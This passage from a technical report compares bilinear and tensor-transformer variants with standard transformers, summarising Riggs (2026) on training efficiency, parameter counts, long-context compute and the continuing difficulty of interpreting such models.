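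These comparisons cover only the MLPs. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, also tested bilinear attention, the polynomial form that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used. Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text until they reached the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs performed about equally well. The model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches than the standard model to reach that loss.

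The comparison is rough. The bilinear models had about 10% more parameters, and softmax attention ran faster because Riggs had optimised software for it, so the 4% refers to training steps, not time. The bilinear models also normalised the queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation. At the size of GPT-2 Small, they did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. Allowing for these uncertainties, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

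Bilinear attention could be more efficient than standard attention on very long texts, because its computation can grow in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length. By Riggs's formula, it needs less computation once the length exceeds the square of the head width, which is about 16,000 tokens for a width of 128 (the post also gives 1,600, apparently by mistake). The saving comes with a limit on the rank of the attention pattern, which makes bilinear attention less expressive.

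None of these studies compares models at the scale of leading commercial ones, and small differences can grow with size. But the measured drops in performance are modest enough that performance does not look like the main obstacle. Understanding the models is harder. Riggs has since reported that reverse-engineering even one language task in a tensor network remains very difficult, despite the available linear algebra, and that Riggs cannot yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.
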